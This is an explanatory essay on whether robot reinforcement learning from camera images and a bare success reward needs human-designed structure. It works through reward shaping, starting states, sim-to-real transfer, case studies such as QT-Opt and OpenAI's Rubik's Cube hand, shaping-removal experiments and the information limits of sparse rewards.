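# Does reinforcement learning from pixels with only a scalar reward need human-engineered structure?

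## What does learning from pixels with only a scalar reward mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a score, and is adjusted by an algorithm so that high scores become more likely. In robotics, the controller is often a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs motor commands. The score, called the scalar reward, is a single number given at each step or at the end of an attempt. It does not show how the controller should change. For example, a reward of 0 does not show whether the gripper missed the object, dropped it or carried it to the wrong place.

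Researchers disagree about how much else a robot needs in order to learn a skill from pixels and a scalar reward. In one example task, a robot arm with a two-finger gripper must pick up a peg and push it all the way into a closely fitting hole in a board. The peg and board lie on a table, and a camera points down at both.

### The parts of the problem

The state is the complete physical situation at a given moment, including where the peg lies, how the arm is bent and how fast it is moving, and how much friction there is between peg and board. The robot never has all of this information, only an observation, which here is a camera image and perhaps its own joint angles. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe sensor readings as evidence from which a robot can infer the state. One image does not show how fast the peg is sliding,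 and the gripper may cover the hole during alignment. Engineers therefore often give the network a short history of observations and actions, or use a network with memory. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that memory helps only if the history contains the missing information.

An action is whatever the controller sends out at each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) sorts actions into three levels: commands to joints or motors, commands about where the gripper should go, and longer routines such as a complete grasp. In *VE2VF* (2026), which covers manipulation with a lot of contact, each action is a displacement of the gripper, clipped to keep the robot inside a bounded region.

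The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. During training it is usually partly random. For an observation o, the network assigns a probability π(a | o) to each possible action a, and the robot samples an action from those probabilities. Without some randomness, the arm could repeat the same near miss indefinitely.

An episode is one attempt at the task. It begins with a reset, when a person, a script or a simulator puts the scene into a starting state, and it ends on success, on failure or when time runs out. In the simulated assembly system in *AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026), the policy acts 25 times a second and has 15 seconds to assemble a part, so an episode can contain up to 375 actions.

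The learner's objective is the return, which adds up the rewards of an episode and usually counts later rewards for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

Here rₖ is the reward after the k-th action, n is the number of actions, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward is 1 on insertion and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Inserting the peg at the 200th action, after eight seconds, gives a return of 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 0.14. Inserting it at the 100th action gives about 0.37, and a failed attempt gives 0. With a discount, faster insertion therefore earns a higher return even when the reward only signals success. The best policy has the highest average return over the starting states, the policy's own randomness and randomness in the physics.

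A sparse reward is zero except when the task is complete, and it is binary if its only values are 0 and 1. *Reverse curriculum generation for reinforcement learning agents* (Florensa, 2017) describes a sparse binary reward as the most natural choice for placing a ring onto a peg, a close relative of the peg task. A dense reward also scores partial progress. For example, it might increase as the gripper nears the peg and as the peg lines up with the hole. Adding such terms is called reward shaping. According to *RMTL* (2026), sparse rewards require excessive exploration, while dense rewards based on distances are prone to local minima, where small changes stop helping although the task is unsolved. Distance rewards also require privileged state, which is exact information, such as the peg's position, that a simulator or an extra sensor supplies in training but the deployed robot lacks.

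The word "pixels" in the question usually implies an end-to-end policy, which is one neural network trained as a whole to map sensor input to motor commands. In the older approach to putting a peg in a hole, one program estimates the hole's position from the image, another plans a path and a third follows it. An end-to-end network, if all goes well, learns to extract the position without being explicitly trained to locate the hole, because doing so raises the return. Ibarz and colleagues count this joint training of perception and control among the attractions of deep reinforcement learning. However, "end-to-end" describes the policy and doesn't specify where the reward comes from. They point out that if the robot has only images, the reward must be computed from images too, and deciding whether the peg is in the hole can require the kind of hand-designed vision system that learning from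 images was supposed to replace. The alternative is to fit the workspace with extra sensors.

### From reward to behaviour

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, work directly on the network's adjustable weights, θ. For each action that the robot took, the algorithm computes the direction in which to change the weights so that this action becomes more probable after the same observation. It then moves the weights in that direction, in proportion to the return that followed. With γ = 1 the update is

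θ ← θ + α · (average over episodes of Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ))

where Gₜ is the sum of rewards from step t onward, α is a step size and ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) is the direction just described. Suppose that in one attempt the arm happened to grip the peg near its end, wobbled on the way to the board, and succeeded. Every action of that attempt becomes a little more probable, the good grip and the pointless wobble alike. Over thousands of attempts the wobble precedes success no more often than its absence does, so its contributions average out, while those of the good grip accumulate. The estimate is noisy. Practical versions therefore train a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and they strengthen the actions that did better than predicted. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Lee describes as often a practical default for robots in simulation, also discourages large changes from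 any one batch of experience. The calculation needs no equations for the physics of peg and board, and the reward can be any test that returns a number.

Running thousands of attempts on a physical arm is a problem. Tang and colleagues note that trial and error in the real world is often inefficient, unsafe or both. An untrained policy may jam the peg or strike the board, and someone has to put the peg back. A simulator computes the motion of the arm, peg and board, draws the image the camera would record, and can run thousands of copies of the scene in parallel. It also stores the exact position of every object, so a line of code can check whether the peg is in. Roboticists then put the trained policy on a real robot, with or without further training there, a step they call sim-to-real transfer.

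Transfer fails when the simulation differs from the real workspace in ways that matter to the task, and an exact replica is usually impossible. Lee recommends measuring the quantities that affect performance most, such as masses, friction and motor limits, and randomly varying the remaining uncertain ones during training. This random variation, called domain randomization, trains the policy on a range of conditions in the hope that the real ones fall within or near it. Too wide a range can make the policy cautious and imprecise, which is a serious problem when the peg fits closely. A less obvious difference is timing, because many simulators pause while the network computes its next action, but a real arm keeps moving. A policy that runs at 10 to 50 steps a second has 20 to 100 milliseconds between updates, and a peg travelling at five centimetres a second moves one to five millimetres in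 that time.

### The dispute

The strong form of the optimistic claim is that a robot with a camera, motors and a success signal will discover everything else given enough practice. The precedent comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed human players without them, with winning and losing as its only reward. Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to robotic assembly and ask, "how much of the strategy must be specified?" Besides saving labour, they hope for dexterous behaviour that no person could feasibly specify or demonstrate, since a designer who rewards one way of gripping a peg may never find out that another works better. Their system works in simulation and takes in point clouds, which are sets of points on the surfaces of the robot and the parts, so it bears more directly on the claim about reward than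 on the claim about pixels. Go is also easier than robotic assembly in one respect, because a computer can reproduce the rules of the game exactly.

The opposing view is that these methods still rely on human knowledge, but in less obvious places. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, use the term "environment shaping" for every choice, including the reward, that makes a training environment easier to learn in. They observe that most practitioners adjust the environment until a standard learning algorithm succeeds, rather than changing the algorithm. Lee agrees that the generality of reinforcement learning does not make it plug-and-play, and Song (2026) makes the criticism more bluntly in the title *Robotics RL is often imitation learning in disguise*. The reward function alone does not show how much a method depends on human knowledge. *VE2VF* uses a reward of 1 for success and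 0 otherwise, which resembles the optimists' approach, but combines it with human demonstrations and corrections.

Both sides accept that somebody must build the robot and define success. They disagree about whether the remaining choices encode knowledge of the particular task. A bonus for tilting a peg upright does, while a speed limit on the joints applies to any task the arm might do. Park and colleagues similarly distinguish modeling, which reproduces the robot and its surroundings in a simulator, from shaping, which changes that model to help learning. Needing only new modeling and a new success test for each new task would largely support those who think human-engineered structure is unnecessary, whereas needing new shaping each time would largely support their opponents.

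### Where a person can put knowledge

Park and colleagues list the reward, the curriculum, the observations and actions, the starting states, the resets and the conditions that end an attempt. For most of these they also describe an "unshaped" version with minimal human design. The simulator, demonstrations and pretrained models belong on the list as well. Applied to the peg, it looks like this:

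| Place | What a person might supply | A version with little design |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Bonuses for approaching, lifting and aligning the peg | 1 when the peg is in, 0 otherwise |
| Starting states and resets | Attempts that begin with the peg in the gripper or partly in the hole | One ordinary scene, with the peg on the table |
| End of an attempt | Stopping as soon as the peg rolls out of reach | A fixed time limit |
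| Curriculum | A wide hole first, then narrower ones | The final task from the start |
| Action space and low-level controller | Gripper displacements that a tuned controller converts into smooth motion | Raw motor torques |
| Observations and visual features | The peg's position relative to the hole, or an image cropped around the hole | The unprocessed camera image |
| Simulator | Measured friction and chosen ranges of random variation | Practice on the real robot only |
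| Demonstrations | Recordings of a person steering the arm through the insertion | None |
| Pretrained models | A network that already recognizes objects or follows instructions | A network with random initial weights |

Some of these entries involve more engineering than they seem to. The low-level controller, the fast program that turns the policy's output into motor torques, also determines whether the arm resists or yields when something pushes against it. When a peg has caught on the rim of a hole, yielding may be much of the solution. Setting up starting states can also require a learned skill. Park and colleagues report that engineers have trained a separate grasping policy and collected the grasps it produced so that attempts could begin with an object already in a robot hand.

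The "unshaped" observation that Park and colleagues propose is the entire raw state of the simulator, which includes the exact position of the peg. A camera image also contains no hand-picked features, but it doesn't give that position directly, so learning from it is harder. Designers often get around this with teacher–student distillation, in which they train one policy on privileged state and then train a camera-based policy to copy its actions. They can also use a frozen encoder, which is a vision network trained earlier on other images whose weights stay fixed while the policy learns. Vision-language-action models are larger pretrained networks that take images and an instruction and output robot actions. In each case, the final policy may run from pixels, but part of its competence came from somewhere other than the scalar reward.

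A designer can also move knowledge from one row to another. For example, they can delete the bonus for reaching the hole and start more attempts near the hole instead, which makes the reward function look purer.

### Specification and guidance

Human input can be task specification, which defines what counts as success, or guidance, which gives instructions or hints for achieving it. The two are easy to confuse. As a rough test, an input is task specification if changing it would change which outcomes count as success.

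Zhang and colleagues give a reward of 1 when the part comes within 1 millimetre of its fully assembled position. This threshold is specification because it defines what counts as success. If it were 10 millimetres, a peg that still sticks out by nine would pass. A bonus for moving the gripper towards the peg is guidance because removing it doesn't change what counts as success, though the robot may never learn the task without it.

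Starting an attempt with the peg half inserted falls between the two. It doesn't change the definition of success or reward any particular movement, but the learner begins a short push away from the reward and may well reach it by chance. Whoever prepared that start had to know that a half-inserted peg is on the way to a fully inserted one, and had to have a way of putting it there. Zhang and colleagues include partly assembled parts among their starting states, along with parts that lie loose, sit in the gripper or hover near their destination. The policy receives no label for its current stage and no instruction to go through the stages in order.

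The mathematics does not resolve the ambiguity. A policy is trained to maximize its average return over the starting states, so the distribution of those states (which situations attempts begin from, and how often) is formally part of the problem. A designer who adds starts with the peg half inserted has formally specified a slightly different task. In practice, though, the designer wants a robot that can handle a peg that starts on the table, and uses the other starts to help it learn.

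Park and colleagues treat shaping as a function f that turns an unmodified reference environment into a training environment. They score the resulting policy in a separate, unshaped test environment, and the designer's problem is to choose the f whose trained policy scores best there. If the test begins with the peg on the table, training episodes that start with the peg half-inserted belong to f and count as help. Once someone has fixed the test, this framework determines what counts as help, but it does not measure how much knowledge about pegs f contains, which is what the two camps are arguing about.

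Even terms inside the reward can be hard to classify as guidance or specification. Zhang and colleagues subtract a small cost for large actions, fast joint motion and high torque. They say this cost contains no information about assembly progress, but it does express a preference about how the robot moves, so for an owner who wants a gentle robot, it is specification. Guidance can also become specification by accident. If the bonus for being near the peg is large enough, hovering beside the peg earns more than inserting it, and a learner that hovers has correctly solved the problem its designer wrote down. Bonuses that use potential-based shaping avoid this problem.

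## How much human structure did the best-known systems contain?

Three systems built between 2015 and 2019 became reference points for robot learning from images and rewards: a Berkeley robot that turned camera images into motor torques, a group of Google robot arms that learned to grasp, and an OpenAI hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. Newer systems have since surpassed them, but the papers on these three describe the rewards, sensors, starting states and training data in enough detail to show where people supplied knowledge of the task.

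### Guided policy search

Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, asked whether vision and control work better when trained together. They gave a PR2, a two-armed research robot, four tasks: hooking a coat hanger over a rack, screwing a cap onto a bottle, pushing a block through the matching hole of a shape-sorting cube, and sliding a toy hammer's claw beneath a plastic nail. The finished controller was an end-to-end policy, a network with 92,000 weights that converted a camera image and the arm's joint readings into torques for seven joints twenty times a second.

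Training such a network directly by trial and error would have taken a prohibitive amount of robot time. Guided policy search leaves the trial and error to much simpler controllers and trains the network to copy them:

1. People choose a few target positions, for example nine places for the bottle. Each position gets its own controller, which computes the torques as uₜ = Kₜxₜ + kₜ plus noise. Here xₜ is the full state at step t, and the coefficients Kₜ and kₜ differ from step to step.
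2. The robot runs each controller and records the states, torques and camera images.
3. The algorithm fits a linear model of how the torques change the state. The model holds only near the recorded movements.
4. Using this model and the cost function, the algorithm computes better coefficients, working backwards from the last time step. A limit on the size of the change keeps the new controller in the region where the model is accurate.
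5. The network learns to reproduce the controllers' torques from the images and joint readings. It does not receive the target's position.
6. The algorithm penalizes disagreement between the controllers and the network, which pushes the controllers towards behaviour that the network can reproduce. Then the cycle repeats.

In imitation learning, small copying errors commonly lead a network into situations its training data did not cover, where its errors grow. The last step addresses this by adapting the controllers to the network, which keeps the training data close to what the network will encounter. Guided policy search is thus an early relative of teacher–student distillation.

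The controllers needed privileged state, namely the exact position of the target. For most tasks the robot held the target in its left gripper, so it could calculate the target's position from its joint angles. Levine and colleagues call this reliance both a weakness and a strength. It cut training to between 156 and 288 attempts per task, with about 15 minutes of robot motion, but freely moving objects would have required something like a motion-capture system.

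The vision layers were also pretrained. The robot moved the target around and recorded about 1,000 images with the target's position and orientation, or pose, and the network first learned to predict the pose from the image. Its lowest layer started with weights from a network trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The architecture also suited the problem because it reduced each visual feature to a pair of image coordinates. Its pose estimates were off by 1.3 centimetres on average, compared with 2.6 to 4.8 centimetres for more standard designs.

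The cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed, was

ℓ = 0.001 d² + log(d² + α) + 0.01 ‖u‖²

where d is the distance between points on the gripper and the places where those points should end up, ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared torques, and α is a constant that keeps the logarithm finite when d reaches zero. The first term draws the gripper in from far away. The logarithm is steep near the target, so it makes the last few millimetres count. For the bottle, the designers added a penalty whenever the wrist turned at a speed other than the one they had chosen, so the idea of twisting the cap came from them.

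The cost gave the algorithm much more information than a bare success signal would have. It also gave more than a dense scalar reward would have, because step 4 uses the slope and curvature of the cost formula. A learner that receives only a number has to discover by trial which movements improve that number, whereas guided policy search could calculate this from the formula and its fitted model.

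The experiments did show that training vision and control together helps. Levine and colleagues compared the full method with a version whose vision layers stayed fixed after learning to predict the pose. At the training positions, the full method inserted the block in 96% of trials, against 70% with fixed layers, and screwed on the cap in 89%, against 56%. A more traditional version, which passed only the estimated pose to the controller, never inserted the block. Its estimates were about a centimetre off, and many of the tasks allowed errors of only a few millimetres. Joint training found visual features that the layers had not learned from predicting the pose, the training target the designers chose.

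### Half a million grasps

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) came much closer to learning from pixels and a scalar reward. Seven robot arms, each with one over-the-shoulder camera, practised picking objects out of bins. An arm received a reward of 1 if it ended the episode holding an object above a set height and 0 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.05 for each earlier step. The final policy learned only from real grasps, and nobody steered the arms through the task.

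The method is a form of Q-learning. A network estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in situation s. Its training target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation, so over many updates the value of a successful grasp spreads back to the movements that led to it. The robot chooses an action by sampling 64 candidates, keeping the six with the highest estimated values, sampling 64 more around those six, and picking from the new set. The network can learn from grasps made by any policy, so Kalashnikov and colleagues could reuse 580,000 attempts from four months of experiments, about 800 robot hours. After they added 28,000 attempts by the latest policy, the system succeeded in 96% of attempts on objects it had not encountered in training.

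To supply the reward at this scale, the robots had to score their own attempts. After each one, the arm moved out of view and the camera photographed the bin. The arm then tried to drop whatever it was holding back into the bin, and the camera took a second picture. If the two pictures differed by more than a threshold, the grasp counted as a success. This test needs no object recognition or human labels, and dropping the object also resets the scene. Of the 28 failures recorded in the final evaluation, three were successful grasps that the test had missed.

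Kalashnikov and colleagues could use so little reward engineering partly because they chose a task with a simple success test and almost no work to reset. Few tasks are this convenient. Subtracting two images shows that something changed, which is enough when the robot can pick up any object, but it would not show whether a peg had gone all the way into its hole. Dropping the peg also would not put it back in a useful starting position.

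The researchers still had to help the learner start, because random movements produced successful grasps too rarely to learn from. They wrote a script that moved the open gripper to a random spot, lowered it, closed it and lifted it, which succeeded 15% to 30% of the time. According to the main text, this script started the data collection, but according to an appendix, the real robots used a grasping model from earlier research instead. Either way, the first data came from a system that already had a rough ability to grasp. In simulation, both methods led to the same final performance.

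The script alone was not sufficient. In a simulated comparison, a policy trained on 300,000 steps of scripted data reached 20% success, and one trained on the same amount of data from a half-trained policy reached 37%. A policy trained on half of each dataset reached 86%. The script's movements were too uniform to show what happens when a gripper moves differently, and the half-trained policy supplied that variety.

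The finished QT-Opt policy went well beyond the help it started with. It pushed blocks apart to make room for the gripper, knocked over a ketchup bottle to get a better hold, and tried again when an object slipped. In one test, the experimenters pushed a tennis ball away the first time it came between the fingers. QT-Opt still picked it up in 28 of 38 attempts, against 4 of 25 for the earlier grasping method. None of these behaviours had its own reward, which is good evidence that a success signal can produce strategies the designers did not specify.

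Kalashnikov and colleagues say they gave the model "no prior knowledge about objects, physics, or motion planning." That is fair but incomplete, because besides images the policy received the gripper's height and whether the gripper was open or closed. In a test on the fixed dataset, without the time penalty, success was 53% with images only, 58% with the gripper's status added and 70% with its height as well. Almost any arm can provide these readings, so they contain little knowledge about grasping, but using them means the policy did not learn strictly from pixels. The time penalty also helped, raising the image-only result from 53% to 63%. It specifies a preference for fast grasps, and evidently it also guided learning.

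The team first wrote a rule that ended an attempt based on the gripper's height and whether it was closed. When they let the policy decide when to stop instead, success on the fixed dataset rose from 81% to 87%. After further practice on the robots, the two versions were nearly equal, at 95% and 96%.

### The Rubik's Cube hand

Of the three systems, the Rubik's Cube hand had the most human-engineered structure. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used PPO to train a controller for a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation, then ran it on the real hand. Manipulating the cube with one hand is physically much harder than grasping.

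A classical program called Kociemba's solver worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy carried out the turns one at a time. The researchers also planned part of how the policy handled the cube. They had found the top face far easier to turn than the others, so they allowed only two kinds of subgoal: turning the top face by 90 degrees, or flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

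The reward had three terms: the amount by which the cube had moved closer to the current subgoal at each step, a bonus of 5 for reaching the subgoal, and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube. The first term is clearly guidance, but it is sensible because it scores the change in distance. Moving away from the subgoal and back again therefore cancels out, apart from any discounting, and the hand can't collect reward by hovering near the subgoal.

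The policy received no images. Its inputs were the fingertip positions, the cube's position and orientation, and the angles of the cube's six faces. On the real hand, a motion-capture system measured the fingertip positions. During training, the critic also received the simulator's exact positions and velocities. A separate vision network estimated the cube's pose from three cameras. It was trained on computer-generated images labeled with the correct answers, rather than on a reward.

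Estimating the face angles from images was hard because the fingers and palm hide much of the cube and an ordinary centre sticker looks the same after a quarter turn. For most experiments, the team rebuilt a commercial cube with internal sensors that sent each face's angle over Bluetooth. For the vision-only version, they cut a corner out of each centre sticker and wrote a program that tracked the faces over time. Cameras supplied the cube's position and orientation in both versions.

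The main new method was automatic domain randomization. In ordinary domain randomization, a person sets the ranges for simulated properties such as friction, but the automatic version adjusts them during training. Each property starts at a single value, usually one measured on the real robot. The algorithm then repeatedly sets one property to the edge of its current range and records how well the policy performs. If the average score is above an upper threshold, the range widens by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the range narrows. Training therefore becomes harder as the policy improves. People still choose the properties, the thresholds and the starting values.

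On a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target orientations, a policy trained with automatic ranges achieved 13.3 successive targets on the real hand, out of a maximum of 50. A policy trained with hand-set ranges, given equal training time and computing power, achieved 2.7. The hand-set ranges dated from an earlier version of the hardware, and nobody had retuned them. An old policy that had once averaged 18.8 targets averaged 4.0 on the updated setup. Hand tuning had worked, but it had to be redone whenever the robot or the simulator changed.

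The final cube policy had roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. During the several months of training, the team kept changing the simulator, the randomization algorithm, the training settings and the network. To avoid starting over when they changed the network's design, they trained the new network to copy the old one. Human judgement therefore also shaped the policy during training, in ways that a list of reward terms and inputs does not show.

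Akkaya and colleagues tested the policy with ten attempts at a scramble that required 26 face turns and 17 flips. For convenience, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is physically about as hard as solving it. With the sensor-equipped cube, the hand got at least halfway in six attempts and finished two. With cameras alone, it got halfway in two and finished none.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of deep learning, objected to how OpenAI had presented the work (Wiltz, 2019, *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*). His main points were that the hand had not learned how to solve the puzzle, that it succeeded only 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, that the skill had not been shown to carry over to other objects, and that both the hand and the cube had extra sensors. Marcus called the work impressive but suggested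 "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning" as a better title.

The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, complained of "bad faith criticism." According to Wiltz, Wojciech Zaremba, who led the robotics team, said that the team also had results without the sensors, but that these were weaker and were limited mainly by the vision system, which could be improved. Marcus replied that the success rate without sensors was zero on the full task, and Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." The ten published trials support Marcus on the full scramble, although the hand got halfway in two of them.

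OpenAI's best defence is that it had disclosed the solver. The paper describes the problem as one of "sensing and control, *not* finding the solution sequence," and OpenAI's announcement also names Kociemba's algorithm. Ordinary software could already solve the puzzle, so learning that part would have added little to robotics. Marcus was right that "solving" invited a misunderstanding. The Next Web quotes a Washington Post headline saying the hand had learned to solve the cube "on its own." But the dense reward, the separate vision network and the motion capture matter more to the question of human structure than the solver does, because they supported the part of the task that the robot learned.

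OpenAI later closed its robotics programme (Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*). According to *Bye Bye Bots*, Zaremba said a lack of data had been holding the work back.

### Taking the structure away

Park and colleagues tested how much of the human-supplied structure was necessary by removing the design choices from three standard simulated tasks in IsaacGymEnvs, a widely used collection of training environments. In AllegroHand, a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation. Humanoid and Anymal are walking tasks for a two-legged and a four-legged robot, respectively.

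They started with the environments as published and replaced one component at a time with an "unshaped" version. For instance, AllegroHand normally accepts target joint positions, smooths them and converts them into torques, while the unshaped version accepts raw torques. With early termination, an attempt ends once it has clearly failed, for example when the object falls out of the hand or the humanoid's torso drops too low, while the unshaped version runs until a fixed time limit. After training, they tested every policy the same way, in a fully unshaped environment. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

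| Training environment | AllegroHand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shaping kept | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Raw torques as actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Entire simulator state as observation | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| A single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| A single goal | 141,155 | not reported | −2,516 |

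Most removals severely hurt performance, and the reward was often not the most important component. In Humanoid, agents kept about 70% of their score with a sparse reward but lost nearly all of it with raw torques or unselected observations. In AllegroHand, the score fell to zero with the sparse reward, and also when early termination or the varied starting states were removed. Much of the human contribution to these environments is therefore outside their reward functions.

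Removing a few of the designers' choices improved test scores. Training AllegroHand on a single goal more than tripled its score, possibly because the unshaped test also used a single goal and the policy could specialize in it. But that doesn't explain why the same change ruined Anymal's performance. Anymal did slightly better without early termination or varied starting states.

Park and colleagues then asked whether someone could find a good design by improving one component at a time. At each step they tried the human-designed version of each component and kept the change that helped most. In all three tasks this search could get stuck at a design that no single change would improve, even though changing two to four components together would have improved it. This can happen because observations that work well with one action space may be useless with another.

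Automating the design was harder when several parts had to be designed together. Park and colleagues tested Eureka, a method in which a language model writes reward functions as code, trains policies with them and revises the best one. They extended it to design observations and actions too, and ran it on the Anymal task using GPT-4 and five rounds of 16 candidates. The human design scored 0.973. When Eureka designed only one part and people had already designed the rest, it scored 0.986 for the reward, 0.967 for the observations and 0.982 for the actions. The score fell to 0.536 when it designed the reward and actions together, and to 0.196 when it designed the reward and observations together. When it had to design all three, GPT-4 produced no working code.

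These failures come from a small search in 2024, so they don't show that current models would fail, but the successes are still informative. A language model can replace the person who writes a reward, but it draws on what people have written about robots and code, so it still depends on human knowledge. Park and colleagues recommend larger searches, better prior knowledge for the models that propose designs, and adjusting the design during training. They also want benchmarks to include unshaped environments, because a new algorithm tested only on environments that people have tuned for PPO may look better or worse than it is.

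### What removal tests can measure

A removal test measures how much a component matters while everything else stays the same. It can show whether a system depends on its dense reward, for example, but it doesn't divide the credit among the components. Removing any one of three components reduced AllegroHand's score to zero, and those components can't each be responsible for the whole score.

Removing one piece of structure at a time can also understate how much structure a system needs. Suppose someone trains a system on the peg task with both a bonus for approaching the hole and some attempts that start with the peg half inserted. Either might be enough to get learning started. Removing either one alone would then do no harm, so a tester would conclude that both were unnecessary, even though removing them together could make the task unlearnable. Newer methods that replace a shaped reward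 with varied starting states depend on this kind of substitution.

The results also depend on what replaces the missing component. Park and colleagues used raw simulator state as the unshaped observation, and that state still contains exact positions. None of their experiments used camera images, so their evidence applies more to the claim about scalar rewards than to the claim about pixels. Only their AllegroHand experiments involve manipulation.

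A score of zero means that this algorithm failed with these settings and this much training, not that the task is impossible without the component. An engineer who lost the dense reward would normally adjust something else, but the tests didn't include such adjustments. There was also only one score for each condition, with no indication of how much repeated runs would vary.

A component can have a large effect on performance without containing much human knowledge. Ending an attempt when the object falls out of the hand takes one simple rule, but removing that rule hurt performance on AllegroHand as much as removing the whole dense reward. For someone who wants to train robots on thousands of tasks, the work needed for each new task is more relevant, and a removal test doesn't measure it. A rule that can be written once and reused everywhere adds little work per task, even if every task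 depends on it.

The three landmark systems include smaller tests of the same kind, and in several of them learning did better than the human design it replaced. This was true of the jointly trained visual features on the PR2, the learned stopping rule in QT-Opt and the automatic ranges for the Rubik's Cube hand. But each test left the rest of the system in place, so none removed all the guidance at once. None of the three final systems learned from pixels and a success signal alone. QT-Opt came closest, and its task had the easiest success test.

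| System | What people specified | What guided the learning | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR2 policies, Levine and colleagues | The final position of the object in the gripper; low torques | Distance cost at every step; a chosen wrist speed for the bottle cap; known target positions in training; vision layers that first learned to predict pose | Torques for each task; visual features better suited to control than the pose features |
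| QT-Opt, Kalashnikov and colleagues | Any object held above a set height, checked by comparing images; a preference for speed | First grasps from a script or an earlier model; gripper height and status; movement commands for the gripper instead of torques | Where and how to grasp; pushing objects apart; trying again after a slip; when to stop |
| Rubik's Cube hand, Akkaya and colleagues | The cube orientation and face angles for each subgoal; not dropping the cube | The solver's sequence of moves; turning only the top face; reward for progress; motion capture and, in most tests, sensors in the cube; a calibrated simulator with automatic randomization | Finger movements for turns and flips; recovery from mistakes; pose estimation, by a separate network with labelled images |

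## Why is a bare success signal hard to learn from?

In QT-Opt, the robot only had to grasp objects, yet random movements still succeeded too rarely to learn from. To insert a peg, a robot must reach it, grasp it, lift it and push it into the hole, all in one attempt. If an untrained policy completes each step by chance once in 20 tries, it completes all four once in 20⁴ = 160,000 attempts. At 15 seconds per attempt, one robot would need about 28 days of non-stop practice per success, not counting the time to put the peg back.

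A simulator shortens the wait by running many copies of the scene in parallel. With 64,000 copies, 160,000 attempts take under a minute of simulated time, though the computer may need longer to calculate them. The wait still grows quickly as tasks become harder. If each stage succeeded once in 100 tries, a success would take 100 million attempts on average, or about 48 years on one robot and six and a half hours of simulated time across the 64,000 copies.

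This calculation assumes that the stages are independent, so the chance of inserting the peg is the same however the gripper came to hold it. Real tasks are often harder than this. A lucky grasp usually leaves the peg crooked or barely held. A policy that closes the gripper at random also opens it at random, so it will probably drop the peg on the way. Random motor commands also tend to cancel out, which leaves the arm jittering near its starting position.

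Running more copies of the simulation doesn't help much if they all keep revisiting the same narrow range of situations. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek et al., 2026) reports that standard exploration saturates for this reason as the number of copies grows.

A policy-gradient learner with a 0/1 reward learns nothing until its first success, because every return before then is zero, which makes every update zero.

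### Counting the bits

Information theory gives a more general version of the problem. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a policy succeeds with probability p, the outcome of an attempt carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits.

If an agent succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a success gives about 10 bits of information but happens only about once in a thousand attempts. A failure gives almost no information because it was nearly certain. The average is about 0.011 bits per attempt, compared with a maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5.

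The essay *bits per sample* compares this with supervised learning, where the learner is told the right answer and gains −log₂ p bits. The table also gives the chance that a batch of eight attempts contains both a success and a failure.

| Success rate | Bits from a 0/1 outcome | Bits from the right answer | Chance of both outcomes in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 160,000 | 0.00012 | 17.3 | 0.005% |
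| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 8 | 0.54 | 3.0 | 66% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 99% |

The last column matters for algorithms that learn by comparing attempts at the same task, since eight failures give them nothing to compare. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance in this column also peaks at a 50% success rate. That work is on language models that write software and solve maths problems, but the same formula applies to a robot, so designers can choose starting states that the policy solves about half the time. The third column fits robotics less well, because the nearest thing to a right answer is a demonstration, which shows only one of many good ways to insert a peg.

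At the 2016 NIPS conference, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning was the bulk, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry (Synced, *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, 2019). His slides for *A Path to AI* (2017) estimate the feedback each provides as "a few bits for some samples" for reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample for supervised learning, and millions of bits for predicting missing parts of the input, such as future video frames. LeCun conceded that the millions of bits were unreliable and said the cherry was not a jab at reinforcement learning, although the same slides say that it "doesn't really work in the real world" without a model of the world.

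The argument has returned in work on language models. John Schulman's *LoRA Without Regret*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, derives a limit on how much policy-gradient methods can learn from each episode. The direction of each update depends only on the policy and what it did, so information about the unknown reward function can enter only through the attempt's score, which multiplies that direction. If the score can take B different values, each episode provides at most log₂ B bits of that information, however large the network is.

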